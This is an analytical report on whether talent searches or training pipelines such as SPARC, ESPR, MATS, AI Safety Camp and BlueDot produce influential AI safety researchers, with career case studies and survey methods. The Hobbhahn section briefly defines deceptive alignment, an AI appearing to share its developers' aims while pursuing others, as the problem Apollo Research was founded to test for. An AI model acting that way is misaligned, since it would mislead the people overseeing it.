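# Talent searches and training pipelines as sources of influential AI safety researchers

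## The question, the programmes and the measures

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on these risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. The guide credits much of that growth to deliberate efforts to recruit and train newcomers. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, has paid for such efforts since at least 2016.

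A funder can try to produce more strong researchers in two ways. A *talent search* picks a few people who show signs of exceptional ability, usually before they have done any work in the field. A *training pipeline* is a sequence of groups, courses and fellowships that takes in many people and keeps fewer at each stage.

Supporters of talent searches and of training pipelines both tend to assume that research talent is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people produce far more than the good ones. 80,000 Hours makes this claim about AI safety and adds that employers often see a wide gap between their first and second choice for a job. If that is right, a funder should care less about headcount than about whether a handful of particular people enter the field. Whether to look for those people early depends on how well early achievement predicts research ability. Funders who think a mathematics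 medal at sixteen is a good guide to research at thirty will pay for a search, while those who think ability shows only in research itself (in the choice of a question, or in what a person does when the experiment fails) will let many people try, because they expect the future star to look much like everyone else at the start.

The two approaches also differ in what they are meant to change. A two-week camp may change what a gifted teenager thinks is worth working on, but it cannot teach them to do research. Most adults who apply for a research fellowship already care about the problem but lack skill, a mentor or a salary.

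### The programmes

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a camp in California for high-school students. According to Davey's *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders* (2018), Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang started it in 2012 and invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted students each summer for two weeks. Critch wrote in *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop* that they had in mind students with top national rankings in mathematics competitions. A former student wrote in *SPARC applications are now live* that the original purpose was to interest such students in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good) and in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), but thought the focus had since widened.

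Its European counterpart, the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), was originally called EuroSPARC, according to EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*, and was running by 2018. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* describes a two-week camp for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Accounts differ on how central AI is to the camp. Davey called it explicitly focused on AI risk, whereas *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, from the organiser FABRIC, lists AI as one subject alongside game theory, cryptography, logic and cognitive science. FABRIC also runs a separate camp for students whose main interest is AI.

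The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) opened in May 2020 to draw students and professors into work on threats to human civilisation, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) reported that SERI began with $7,500 stipends for 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects. In 2026 the summer scheme lasts ten weeks, admits only Stanford students and pairs each with a mentor, according to Stanford CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*.

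MATS is a *mentored fellowship*, meaning a paid period of several weeks or months of research under an established researcher. It grew out of SERI, and 80,000 Hours traces it to a part-time project that Stanford students ran. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first full-scale round had 31 fellows and 7 mentors and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. The plan in MATS's *Summer 2026* was for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The main programme now takes 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows who do well can apply for a further 6 to 12 months. Under the rules in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, any adult may apply, with or without experience in AI safety.

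AI Safety Camp has run since about 2018. It is now a three-month online programme in which small teams work on projects the organisers have approved. People with an idea and some research experience propose the projects, and those accepted choose their team members from the applicants. The ninth edition had 150 participants. The organisers describe the camp as part incubator and part talent funnel, and they look well beyond the usual recruits. Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, mentions newcomers from law and hardware design, and from countries such as India.

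BlueDot Impact teaches introductory courses online. It started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, taught its first AI safety course to 400 people in 2022 and had trained more than 10,000 by 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes the current technical course, which is free and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Participants read alone and then discuss the material in groups of about eight.

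A *university group* here means a student-run group on AI safety or effective altruism, often centred on a weekly reading group. These groups are harder to describe as a whole, since each campus runs its group differently and they have no common founding date or intake. AI Safety Collab, which supplies local groups with a ready-made eight-week course and an optional four-week project, reports that 63% of participants complete the course. 80,000 Hours thinks a good group can greatly raise the number of students who enter the field, but warns that groups easily collapse when the organisers are weak.

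### Strictness and cost

These programmes differ in how strictly they select and how much money they spend per person. Selectivity is fairly easy to describe. Estimating spending per person takes guesswork, because the organisers publish budgets, stipends and grants that cover different things. The best early figure for SPARC is a total budget, in Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*. A comment thread, *Nevertheless, AISC is probably about ~50x cheaper than MATS*, gives estimates for AI Safety Camp and MATS, but the writer speaks for the camp and is only guessing about MATS.

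| Programme | How people get in | Money per person | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Exceptional mathematics, often competition results | About $2,600–3,000 | Open Philanthropy: $90,000 budget in 2015, divided by 30–35 students |
| ESPR | Mathematical talent at 16–19 | About $4,250 | Open Philanthropy: grant of $340,000 over two years, divided by 40 students a year |
| SERI summer fellowship | Stanford students only; application and interview | $8,000 | Stanford CISAC: the 2026 stipend alone |
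| MATS | Several rounds of assessment, then choice by mentors | About $50,000 | *Nevertheless, AISC is probably about ~50x cheaper than MATS*: a guess, stipend included |
| AI Safety Camp | Choice by project leads | $600–3,000 | The same thread: the camp's own estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Application to a free course | Perhaps $1,400 | BlueDot Impact: $5 million raised in 2024, divided by 3,500 people trained |

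The BlueDot figure is the least reliable because it counts money raised in a year rather than money spent. The guess for MATS looks reasonable. In autumn 2026 MATS offers each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, which comes to about $30,000 over ten weeks before counting housing, meals, travel or staff.

SPARC was the most selective programme, yet it cost only about as much per head as a volunteer-heavy online camp, mainly because it was short and nearly all its instructors worked for free. That figure understates the real cost, because the $90,000 does not include the time of Christiano, Steinhardt and their colleagues. Open Philanthropy gave its 2016 grant partly so that they could spend less time on logistics and more on other work.

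The programmes also do not divide neatly into searches and pipelines. MATS resembles a pipeline in that it invites applications from almost anyone and says it wants people whom the usual routes overlook, but it also selects heavily. For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applicants, according to MATS (2026), an analysis of its own admissions. BlueDot runs large, free courses, but its staff also scout for high-potential participants during the course and introduce them to employers, and it has a team called "Talent Investing". Its courses therefore also serve as searches, in which the selectors watch people read and argue for some weeks before choosing.

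The talent search and the training pipeline are better understood as the ends of a range. Programmes along it differ in when they select people and what evidence they have by then. SPARC's organisers choose among teenagers, judging them mostly on their mathematics. A MATS mentor may have work tests, writing samples and sometimes published papers to go on.

Programmes at different points on the range also send participants to one another. Many people go from AI Safety Camp to MATS, and Holton, commenting on a comparison of the two, concluded that they are complements, so a funder cannot cleanly compare what each spends per researcher. If the camp closed, some people who now reach MATS might never apply, and the loss would show up in MATS's results too.

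### Who counts as influential

The number of successes depends on how success is defined, and people in the field use at least three definitions. One is citations, or how often other papers cite the person's work. Another is position, meaning that the person founded or leads an organisation, or leads a team. A third is adoption, meaning that other researchers use a method the person devised or pursue an agenda the person set out.

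MATS uses the first two of these to sum up its own record. It reports more than 12,300 citations to its alumni's publications, and says that 10% of its 527 alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The two figures need not describe the same people. Citation counts are higher for people who work in busy areas and have been publishing for some years, and a middle author on a famous paper gets as many citations as the person who had the idea. Someone whose work stays inside a company or a government office may get none. Founding an organisation is easier to verify, but it depends on money. A foundation that pays for ten new organisations will create ten new founders, regardless of what those organisations achieve.

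Adoption is closest to what most funders want, but it is the hardest to count because somebody has to judge whose idea it was and how much others rely on it. Richard Ngo is a useful test case because he designed the curriculum for an early version of BlueDot's alignment course, according to the course announcement, *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. A widely taught syllabus can shape how newcomers see the whole field, even though writing it earns few citations and does not involve founding an organisation.

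In this report, an *influential researcher* is someone who founded or leads a safety organisation or team, or who originated a method or research agenda that others use. Citations count only as supporting evidence. This definition favours founders, and therefore programmes that encourage people to start organisations or teams, but it disadvantages programmes whose participants are still young. When Open Philanthropy assessed SPARC in 2016, it found the results difficult to judge because the students were still at school and the camp had only existed for a few years.

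### Yield, coverage and cause

*Yield* is the share of a programme's participants who become influential researchers. *Coverage* is the share of influential researchers who passed through the programme. The two measures have the same numerator but different denominators, so one programme can have a higher yield than another but lower coverage.

In a hypothetical field with 50 influential researchers, a talent search admitted 40 teenagers some years ago, and 4 of them are now among the 50. Over the same period, an open course taught 2,000 people, 20 of whom are now among the 50.

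| | Talent search | Open course |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 2,000 |
| Now influential | 4 | 20 |
| Yield | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% | 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1% |
| Coverage | 4 ÷ 50 = 8% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |

Supporters of each programme can cite an accurate figure in its favour. The search's students are ten times as likely as the course's to become influential, but five times as many of the field's leading people took the course. Neither figure shows that the programme had any effect.

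A programme's *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that 3 of the 4 teenagers and 18 of the 20 people from the course would have become influential researchers anyway. Then the search added one influential researcher and the course added two. If all 4 teenagers would have become influential researchers anyway, the search added nobody, but its yield is still 10% and its coverage still 8%.

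High yield is especially easy to misread when admission is strict, because the difference in outcomes may come from who was admitted rather than from what the programme did (a *selection effect*). Teenagers with top national rankings in mathematics have a better than average chance of doing notable research in some field, whether or not they attend a camp. Open courses have a milder form of the problem, since a person who signs up for 30 hours on AI safety was probably already interested. A fair test would compare participants with similar people who did not attend, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place.

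The gap between a raw count and an effect can be very large. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in AI safety. It then supposes that the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That is a tenfold reduction, and the 10% is an assumption chosen for the sake of argument. (These are also jobs of every kind; most people who hold them will not be influential in the sense above.)

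Coverage should count only people who came as participants. Christiano and Steinhardt organised and taught SPARC, so their later prominence is no evidence that the camp finds or develops researchers. More than one programme can also count the same success. AI Safety Camp lists two founders of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, among its alumni. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is an alumnus of MATS and said, in a statement that MATS uses in its recruiting, that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Both programmes may count Apollo towards their coverage, so coverage figures for several programmes can add up to more than 100%. Their counterfactual effects cannot simply be added either, because Apollo might have needed both.

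Hobbhahn's remark is at least a claim about cause, and a founder is better placed than most to make one, though he cannot know what would have happened if he had not attended. Other participants describe a smaller effect. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, guessed that without the camp he would have found full-time work in the field at least a year later. If he is right, the camp hastened his entry into the field rather than causing it, and a funder has to decide how much the extra year of work was worth.

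## How influential researchers entered the field

Estimating coverage, the share of influential researchers who went through a programme, requires first selecting influential researchers and then finding out how each entered the field. The programmes' alumni lists are not enough, because they leave out everyone who entered another way.

### Twelve careers

The twelve researchers below count as influential because of their positions or because others have taken up their work, regardless of how they entered the field. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two clips of a system's behaviour and the system learns to do more of what the person prefers. Chris Olah built up a branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google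 DeepMind, and Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt are chief executive and chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley. Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety. Jacob Steinhardt, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger have led research groups at UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and Anthropic respectively.

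Six of the rows use first-hand accounts, some only in part. Christiano explained his reasons for working on AI in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* and described how he got started in *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session from 2021. Olah told his story in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, and Leike told his to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Nanda and Hobbhahn gave their accounts to Asya Bergal, who makes grants for recruitment and training at Coefficient Giving and included the accounts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The row for Hendrycks relies on an interviewer's summary of a conversation with him.

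| Person | Year of entry | Training | First contact with the ideas | Programmes attended | First safety job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 2015 or earlier | PhD in theoretical computer science, Berkeley | Ethical reasoning about the far future | None mentioned | OpenAI |
| Chris Olah | About 2013 | No degree; informal apprenticeship | Curiosity about how neural networks work | Thiel Fellowship (not about AI) | Internship at Google Brain |
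| Jan Leike | About 2016 | PhD in machine learning, Australian National University | | None mentioned | Future of Humanity Institute, then DeepMind |
| Dan Hendrycks | | Computer science degree; PhD at Berkeley | Advice to go into AI, in his first year at college | None mentioned | |
| Neel Nanda | 2020 | Cambridge degree; no PhD | Online fiction at 14, then the LessWrong forum | ESPR; Cambridge effective altruism group | Internship at the Future of Humanity Institute |
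| Marius Hobbhahn | 2022 | Master's degree and unfinished PhD in machine learning | The book *Superintelligence*, in 2015 | MATS | Own research on a personal grant |
| Steinhardt, Shah, Hubinger, Shlegeris, Barnes, Greenblatt | | | | | |

A blank cell means that first-hand evidence is missing, not that the answer is "none". Some of the years are inferences. For example, according to AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind and, before that, about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

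The share of the twelve researchers who attended MATS is very uncertain because half the rows are empty. Only Hobbhahn certainly attended. If all six people with missing data also attended, the total would be seven, so the share could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. But three of those six are not plausible alumni. Steinhardt was already teaching at SPARC in 2012. Hubinger was Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS, and participants in the pilot round were already reading his work. A member of that pilot group met Shlegeris in 2022 at a workshop that introduced newcomers to established experts. Excluding these three lowers the upper limit to four of twelve, or 33%. The lower limit for ESPR is also based on one person, Nanda.

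The filled rows may also be unrepresentative, because interviewers like unusual careers. 80,000 Hours built its episode on Olah around his lack of a degree. *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26 (Part 2)*, a summary of another 80,000 Hours episode, shows that the episode was built around Nanda leading a team at 26 without a PhD. The unfilled half could easily contain more people who took a doctorate and then a job.

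### Starting before the programmes

Christiano came to AI through ethics. He reasoned that future populations will be very large, so the things most worth influencing now are those that could set the course of civilisation for a long time. These included extinction and a lasting change in what the most powerful agents want. He thought the most likely cause of such a change would be a badly managed handover of decisions from people to AI systems.

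Christiano had learned something about research as an undergraduate, when he tried to prove small theorems in computer science. These were often final projects for graduate classes, where a professor could tell him which problems mattered. Alignment had no such classes, and Christiano recalls that little mentoring was available at the time. He posted early ideas on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He also spent three to six months teaching himself machine learning, which he thinks was useful even though it was a digression. After his PhD he joined OpenAI and eventually managed its alignment team. He left in 2021 to set up the Alignment Research Center.

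Olah's route was stranger. He left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs, and to attend the man's trial. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gives people under 20 money to work on ambitious projects instead of studying. His project was open-source software for 3D printing. About a year later he switched to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto, was running seminars to try out material for a textbook on neural networks, and Olah's main collaborator on the printers had dropped out. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, had also told him over dinner that the printing work did not look valuable but would teach him skills. (Olah was annoyed for some years and later grateful.)

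Nielsen treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months to a year. Olah then wrote to research groups he had no connection with, spending a week on one email, and gave talks about his results. After he spoke at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. He spent most of it trying to work out what was happening inside neural networks, which very few other people were studying at the time.

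The Thiel Fellowship was a talent search, although it had nothing to do with AI safety. Its selectors backed Olah before he had done any machine learning, and the money left him free to change subject. He thinks the endorsement mattered more than the money, because adults who had opposed his plans accepted them once somebody gave him $100,000. He tells almost everyone who asks to go to university, and he thinks the best sign that someone would do well outside it is a large project they have finished on their own initiative. SPARC's founders looked instead for top results in mathematics competitions.

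Leike's career looks the most conventional of the three. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then went to Canberra for a PhD under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general AI. He chose the Future of Humanity Institute because he wanted to do theory, then decided experiments were more valuable and moved to DeepMind. The safety team there was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

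In 2018 Leike advised others to take a similar path. He told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind's safety team was short of people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience, and that newcomers who tried to work independently tended not to succeed. He also warned that people often rush into safety research before they have the skills for it.

Each of the three learned to do research from someone experienced, mostly on subjects other than AI safety. Christiano had professors of theoretical computer science, Olah had Nielsen, and Leike had Hutter. Mentored fellowships are now designed to provide the same thing. These cases don't show that able people will always find a mentor unaided, because all three found one, and there are no comparable podcast interviews with people who wrote to the labs and heard nothing. Olah says that machine learning was easier to get into when it was small and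 growing fast.

### An earlier set of interviews

Other people also entered the field on their own. In 2018, 80,000 Hours interviewed Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler about how they had done it. Ziegler had prepared for his job interview at OpenAI by working through a list of 50 key papers on deep reinforcement learning. The podcast episode prompted an interviewer to collect the stories of eleven more safety researchers, several of whom were still doctoral students. The interviewer warned that the researchers were not a random sample and included only people who had stayed in the field.

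All eleven had studied science, technology or mathematics, most often computer science or mathematics. Most had done some research as undergraduates, usually on something other than safety. Three had begun a PhD and left, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on it. An Anthropic employee replied that none of the company's technical staff had a PhD in machine learning when the employee surveyed them, though the company had since hired two people who did. The employee conceded that Anthropic was probably unusual, but even then a doctorate was not the only way into a technical job in the field.

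The interviewees' community ties were more consistent than their academic backgrounds. All eleven knew the effective altruism movement or the rationality community around LessWrong, and most were active in at least one. Three named *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of advanced AI, as a particular influence on their decision, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours. These ties may have helped the interviewees enter the field, but they may equally reflect how the interviewer found them.

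Seven of the eleven had been through some kind of organised introduction, on a generous count that includes workshops and internships. John Wentworth, for example, worked as a data scientist for five years, quit in 2018, attended a summer fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, and won a grant that autumn. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* during a PhD on an unrelated topic, took an internship in 2018 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and changed his subject and supervisor. Ramana Kumar met collaborators at a MIRI workshop and later joined DeepMind's safety team in its second round of hiring. So the field had small mentored programmes before MATS, and some of its researchers depended on them.

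Two of the eleven summaries contain signs that a talent scout might have spotted the researcher at school. Ethan Perez had competed in mathematics, and Scott Emmons was already doing research in network science. The other nine mention nothing similar, but they are short, and nobody seems to have asked about competition medals. Perez came to AI safety indirectly. He studied computer science, looked for useful applications, found 80,000 Hours' advice about machine learning, and turned to safety during his PhD.

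### People who entered too early to count

MATS ran its first full-scale round in the summer of 2022. By then Christiano had founded an organisation, Olah and Leike had led teams at OpenAI, and Nanda had finished his internships, so none of them could have entered the field through MATS. Among the five people in the table whose entry can be dated, coverage for MATS is one in five. Among those who entered once MATS was running at full scale, it is one in one, since only Hobbhahn remains. The first figure is unfair to MATS, and the second is worthless because it is based on one person.

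The correction would be worth making with a larger list. Suppose that in the hypothetical field of 50 influential researchers, 30 started before a fellowship opened and 10 of the other 20 attended it. Coverage is 10 ÷ 50 = 20% of the whole field, but 10 ÷ 20 = 50% of the people who had the chance to go. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next round should look at the second number, because every future participant will also have the chance to go.

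Age limits a talent search in the same way. A camp for students aged 16 to 19 can find only people who were that age after it opened. Leike was already finishing a PhD in 2016, and Christiano was old enough in 2012 to be one of SPARC's organisers.

Early entrants also had an advantage in becoming influential. Leike told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that the field was full of easy, unsolved problems. A person who arrived then could start a research agenda because nobody else had, whereas someone equally able who arrives in 2026 may join an existing one. Any list of leading figures is therefore weighted towards people who entered before the programmes existed, and recent alumni have had only a few years to catch up. The fairest comparison would take everyone who entered in the same year and compare how those from each programme had done ten years later. This will not be possible for MATS until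 about 2032.

Hardly any training programmes existed when Christiano, Olah and Leike entered the field, so their careers also do not show that the best researchers can do without such programmes.

### Nanda: from online fiction to Anthropic

The fullest accounts of later entrants are the nine that Bergal gathered in March 2026. She asked people she believed were doing high-impact work how they came to it and which influences were the most important or counterfactual. Nanda's account is in his own words. For the others, she used Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise their stories and added their own comments.

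Bergal says she cherry-picked the accounts to some extent and chose people who had started within the past five years or so. She also has a stake in the programmes, because her team funds many of those that appear in the stories and she wrote the piece to persuade more people to run them. At least six of the nine people had taken part in a university group, three had been through MATS and one had been to ESPR. The accounts are good evidence of how a route can work, but these counts can't be used to estimate how often it does.

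At 14, Nanda read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people from the community in person. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group and began to wonder whether he should act on these ideas in his career.

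At that point he was still fairly sure he would go into finance, and AI safety seemed to him "kind of weird and vague". In his second year he had a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, which led him to stop thinking he had to be certain about a career before trying it. The adviser also introduced him to people working on AI safety, some of whom he already knew but had not approached.

He graduated in 2020. The pandemic had made a master's degree unattractive, and he nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm. Instead, he decided to spend a year doing internships in AI safety to gather information. The first, at the Future of Humanity Institute, was theoretical, and he calls it "kind of useless impact wise". The second, at DeepMind, achieved little directly but showed him what the career looked like and taught him real skills. The third, at CHAI, went badly because he was working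 remotely across an eight-hour time difference. Anthropic then offered him a job. His mentor there was Olah, interpretability suited him, and he thinks it was more or less settled from then on that he would stay.

Supporters of talent searches and of training pipelines can both cite this career as evidence. ESPR picked him out as a teenager and gave him ambition and contacts, and he now leads a team at one of the largest AI companies. But after the camp he was still heading for a job in banking or trading, and it took a student group, a careers adviser, three internships and a mentor to change his mind.

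By his own account, the camp played a real but partial role. He already knew the ideas from LessWrong when he arrived at ESPR, and the camp gave him personal ties to a community he had only read about. This was at least two years before he took any step towards a job in it. He moved from finance to safety later, with the call and the internships, and the pandemic was also a factor.

Considering what would have happened without each step doesn't settle how much credit it deserves, either. If Nanda needed contacts in the community, and either ESPR or the Cambridge group would have supplied enough of them, then closing one would have changed nothing, but the field would have lost him if both had closed. If he instead needed both the adviser's encouragement and the internships, each could be credited with his whole career, just as AI Safety Camp and MATS might each be credited with Apollo. Nanda's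 account hints at both possibilities, since the adviser introduced him to some people he already knew but also pushed him to contact them.

### Hobbhahn: from a book to Apollo Research

Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university, in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science in parallel degrees, then went on to a master's and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. In 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant, and he started doing safety research alongside his doctorate. He put the doctorate on hold and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. He founded Apollo to build those tests.

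He told Bergal that "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," a firmer statement than the one MATS uses in its recruiting. His reasons, which an outsider can assess, were that MATS gave him time to work out an agenda and run experiments, and that he found his first colleagues there. A new organisation needs these things, and a doctoral student working on safety in spare hours would have struggled to get them.

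MATS did not bring him into the field, however. He had been preparing for it for about seven years and was already doing paid safety research when he joined. Without MATS, he would probably still have become a safety researcher of some sort. By his account, the programme turned him from a researcher into a founder. A survey would have to cover both what first drew him to the field and how he came to found Apollo to capture the influence of both the book and MATS.

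He also names several other things Apollo may have needed. People he looked up to had taken AI safety seriously early on. Friends in the San Francisco Bay Area and his mentor, Hubinger, encouraged him to try the idea even though it might fail. Donors who fund AI safety work provided the starting capital, without which Apollo would not have opened, however good the fellowship was.

Personal grants are easy to overlook because they aren't part of a camp or course. Hobbhahn says his grant left him with no excuse not to work on safety. He had worried about whether the work was financially responsible and whether it would cost him a stable career, and the grant made both worries seem minor. He was also encouraged that someone thought he was good enough to fund. Olah said almost the same about the Thiel Fellowship ten years earlier. Both men were already working hard on their own projects when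 the money came, which suggests that personal grants can be a cheap way to find talent among people who have already started.

### The Harvard group

Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu are earlier in their careers. Kaufman is on the technical staff at Redwood Research and Wu is on the technical staff at OpenAI. According to Bergal's evidence, neither has yet founded or led a research organisation or team. They do not add to any count of influential researchers, but they describe how a student group works from the inside.

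Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but had assumed it would not arrive in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, and most of his close friends came from it. He met Shlegeris at a retreat for its members, talked to him in a hot tub, and then applied to MATS. He spent his fellowship at Redwood and took time off his degree to stay on. He thinks the group was fairly counterfactual for him, and that without it he would have been more depressed and confused about what to do. He thinks the conversation with Shlegeris was also fairly counterfactual for his present job.

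Wu arrived at Harvard before the group formally existed. When he started, someone gave him *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, and he joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He went on to attend a workshop and a winter interpretability bootcamp, intern at Redwood, and later become the group's director. He gives much of the credit to the older students, who noticed him early and kept pushing him to apply for things.

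The older students were running a talent search, much as BlueDot's staff do during their courses, and they put extra effort into someone they thought promising. This took almost no extra time, because they were having dinner with him anyway. But much depends on the university. Harvard's students are already highly selected, and Redwood's chief executive came to the group's retreat. A group at a less well-connected university could use the same reading list but lack both advantages.

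Before joining MATS, Ryan Kidd was taking a physics PhD at the University of Queensland and helping to run the effective altruism group there. Two research organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, turned him down. He took an early version of the AI Safety Fundamentals course and then joined the MATS pilot. At a workshop in Berkeley in 2022, he met leading researchers and funders. While he was still a MATS participant, he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme. They invited him to join the team, and he has jointly led MATS since late 2022.

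Kidd leads a safety organisation, so he would qualify for the table. But adding him after reading his story would break the rule of choosing people before looking at their routes, and it would raise the count for MATS with someone who became prominent by running it. In his own ranking of seven influences by how much they mattered, he puts the Queensland group first, *The Precipice* second, the Berkeley workshop third and the research phase of MATS last.

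Bergal advises against assuming that these routes still work as they did. Most of the nine became involved in 2022 or earlier, when more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. She thinks newcomers now more often come to the field directly. A 17-year-old today may not need a novel, a forum or a camp to hear that AI could be dangerous. Nanda and Hobbhahn had the most trouble finding a reason to treat the work as a real job and a person in the field who would help them start.

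## What surveyed people say drew them in

Open Philanthropy asked a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023 what had led them to their work. University groups and 80,000 Hours ranked near the top both times. In 2023, only a few respondents mentioned each camp or fellowship, but these programs had also admitted far fewer people, so comparing a talent search with a training pipeline requires dividing each one's mentions by its number of participants.

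### Choosing and weighting the respondents

The first survey ran from September to November 2020 and was open only to people Open Philanthropy invited. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation wanted to know which programmes had helped people into *longtermist* work, meaning work intended to protect or improve the far future. In practice that mostly meant work on AI, pandemics or growing the effective altruism movement, so AI safety researchers made up only part of the sample.

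Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they expected to be especially valuable. As a rough test, an adviser should have considered it worse for the person to be barred from the field for good than for the adviser's second-favourite organisation to lose a $150,000 donation. The survey team also looked for people who had become known since mid-2017, to get evidence about recent programmes. It invited 242 people, offered $200 for a completed form and received 217 responses (about 90%), although the form probably took most people around three hours.

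The high response rate makes non-response bias less of a concern, but the survey could still miss people the advisers had never come across, and some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. The survey also tried to capture recent influences but only partly succeeded. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influences they described dated from 2015 to 2018. MATS did not exist yet, and the teenagers from the first ESPR camp were only in their early twenties when the survey went out.

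A committee and several internal advisers gave each of the 217 respondents a *weight*, a number for how much good they expected that person's career to do. Two people with a weight of 50 counted for as much as one with a weight of 100. Most respondents got less than 100 and a few got far more, so the advisers evidently shared the belief that the best people matter much more than the good ones. The team stressed that the weights were guesses. One adviser filled in a number for everybody, often without knowing the person, and the others then corrected the ones they disagreed with. People who had worked in the field longer tended to score higher, because they had had time to do something impressive.

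### Top factors and impact points

One of the survey's several measures of influence was an open question. It asked respondents what had happened since they became teenagers that raised their expected good effect on the world above that of peers with similar abilities and backgrounds. They then chose the four things that had mattered most, which the team called *top factors*. The team scored each influence by its share of all 867 choices, and usually split a choice equally when it named two influences. The team was counting organisations, writings, meeting places and named individuals, but 62% of the choices were other things, such as supportive families and a general altruistic temperament.

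The second method started from a list of 34 influences. Respondents marked how far each had helped or hindered them, and the team converted the marks into *impact points*:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Slightly helped / slightly hindered | +1 / −1 |
| Helped / hindered | +3 / −3 |
| Helped a lot / hindered a lot | +10 / −10 |

If 20 people said a group had helped them a lot and 5 said it had slightly hindered them, the group got 200 − 5 = 195 points. The team then divided each influence's points by the total for all influences. In the weighted version, it first multiplied each answer by the respondent's weight.

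The two methods gave different rankings, which shows how much a list can prompt people. Local and student groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, when respondents named influences unprompted, but only fourth or seventh when they chose from the list. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second from the list and thirteenth or fifteenth unprompted. The team also checked 50 forms in detail and found that in about a fifth of them, the respondent had named one organisation, piece of writing or meeting place as a top factor but later preferred a different one when choosing from the list. The team suspected that people who see an organisation's name sometimes report whether they like it instead of whether it helped them.

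The team recommended giving its measures equal weight, but the open question seems better for comparing programmes, since a programme can't score well on it merely by being on the list. Its weakness is small numbers, as the influences ranked third, fourth and fifth in the unweighted count each had fewer than 16 mentions.

### A flatter spread than expected

The highest-scoring of the 34 influences had about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none had more than 10% of the total. An equal split would have given each about 3%. Before the survey, Rose and colleagues had thought it plausible that a few efforts would be more than 100 times as influential as the rest.

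The scoring may have made the influences look more equal than they were. Respondents could give a book that changed their life only ten times the credit of something that helped slightly, and they could use the top score only three times. The 34 items were also ones the team already expected to matter. But the spread looked similar on the measures that did not use this scale, and the team found no important influence it had overlooked in the answers to the open question.

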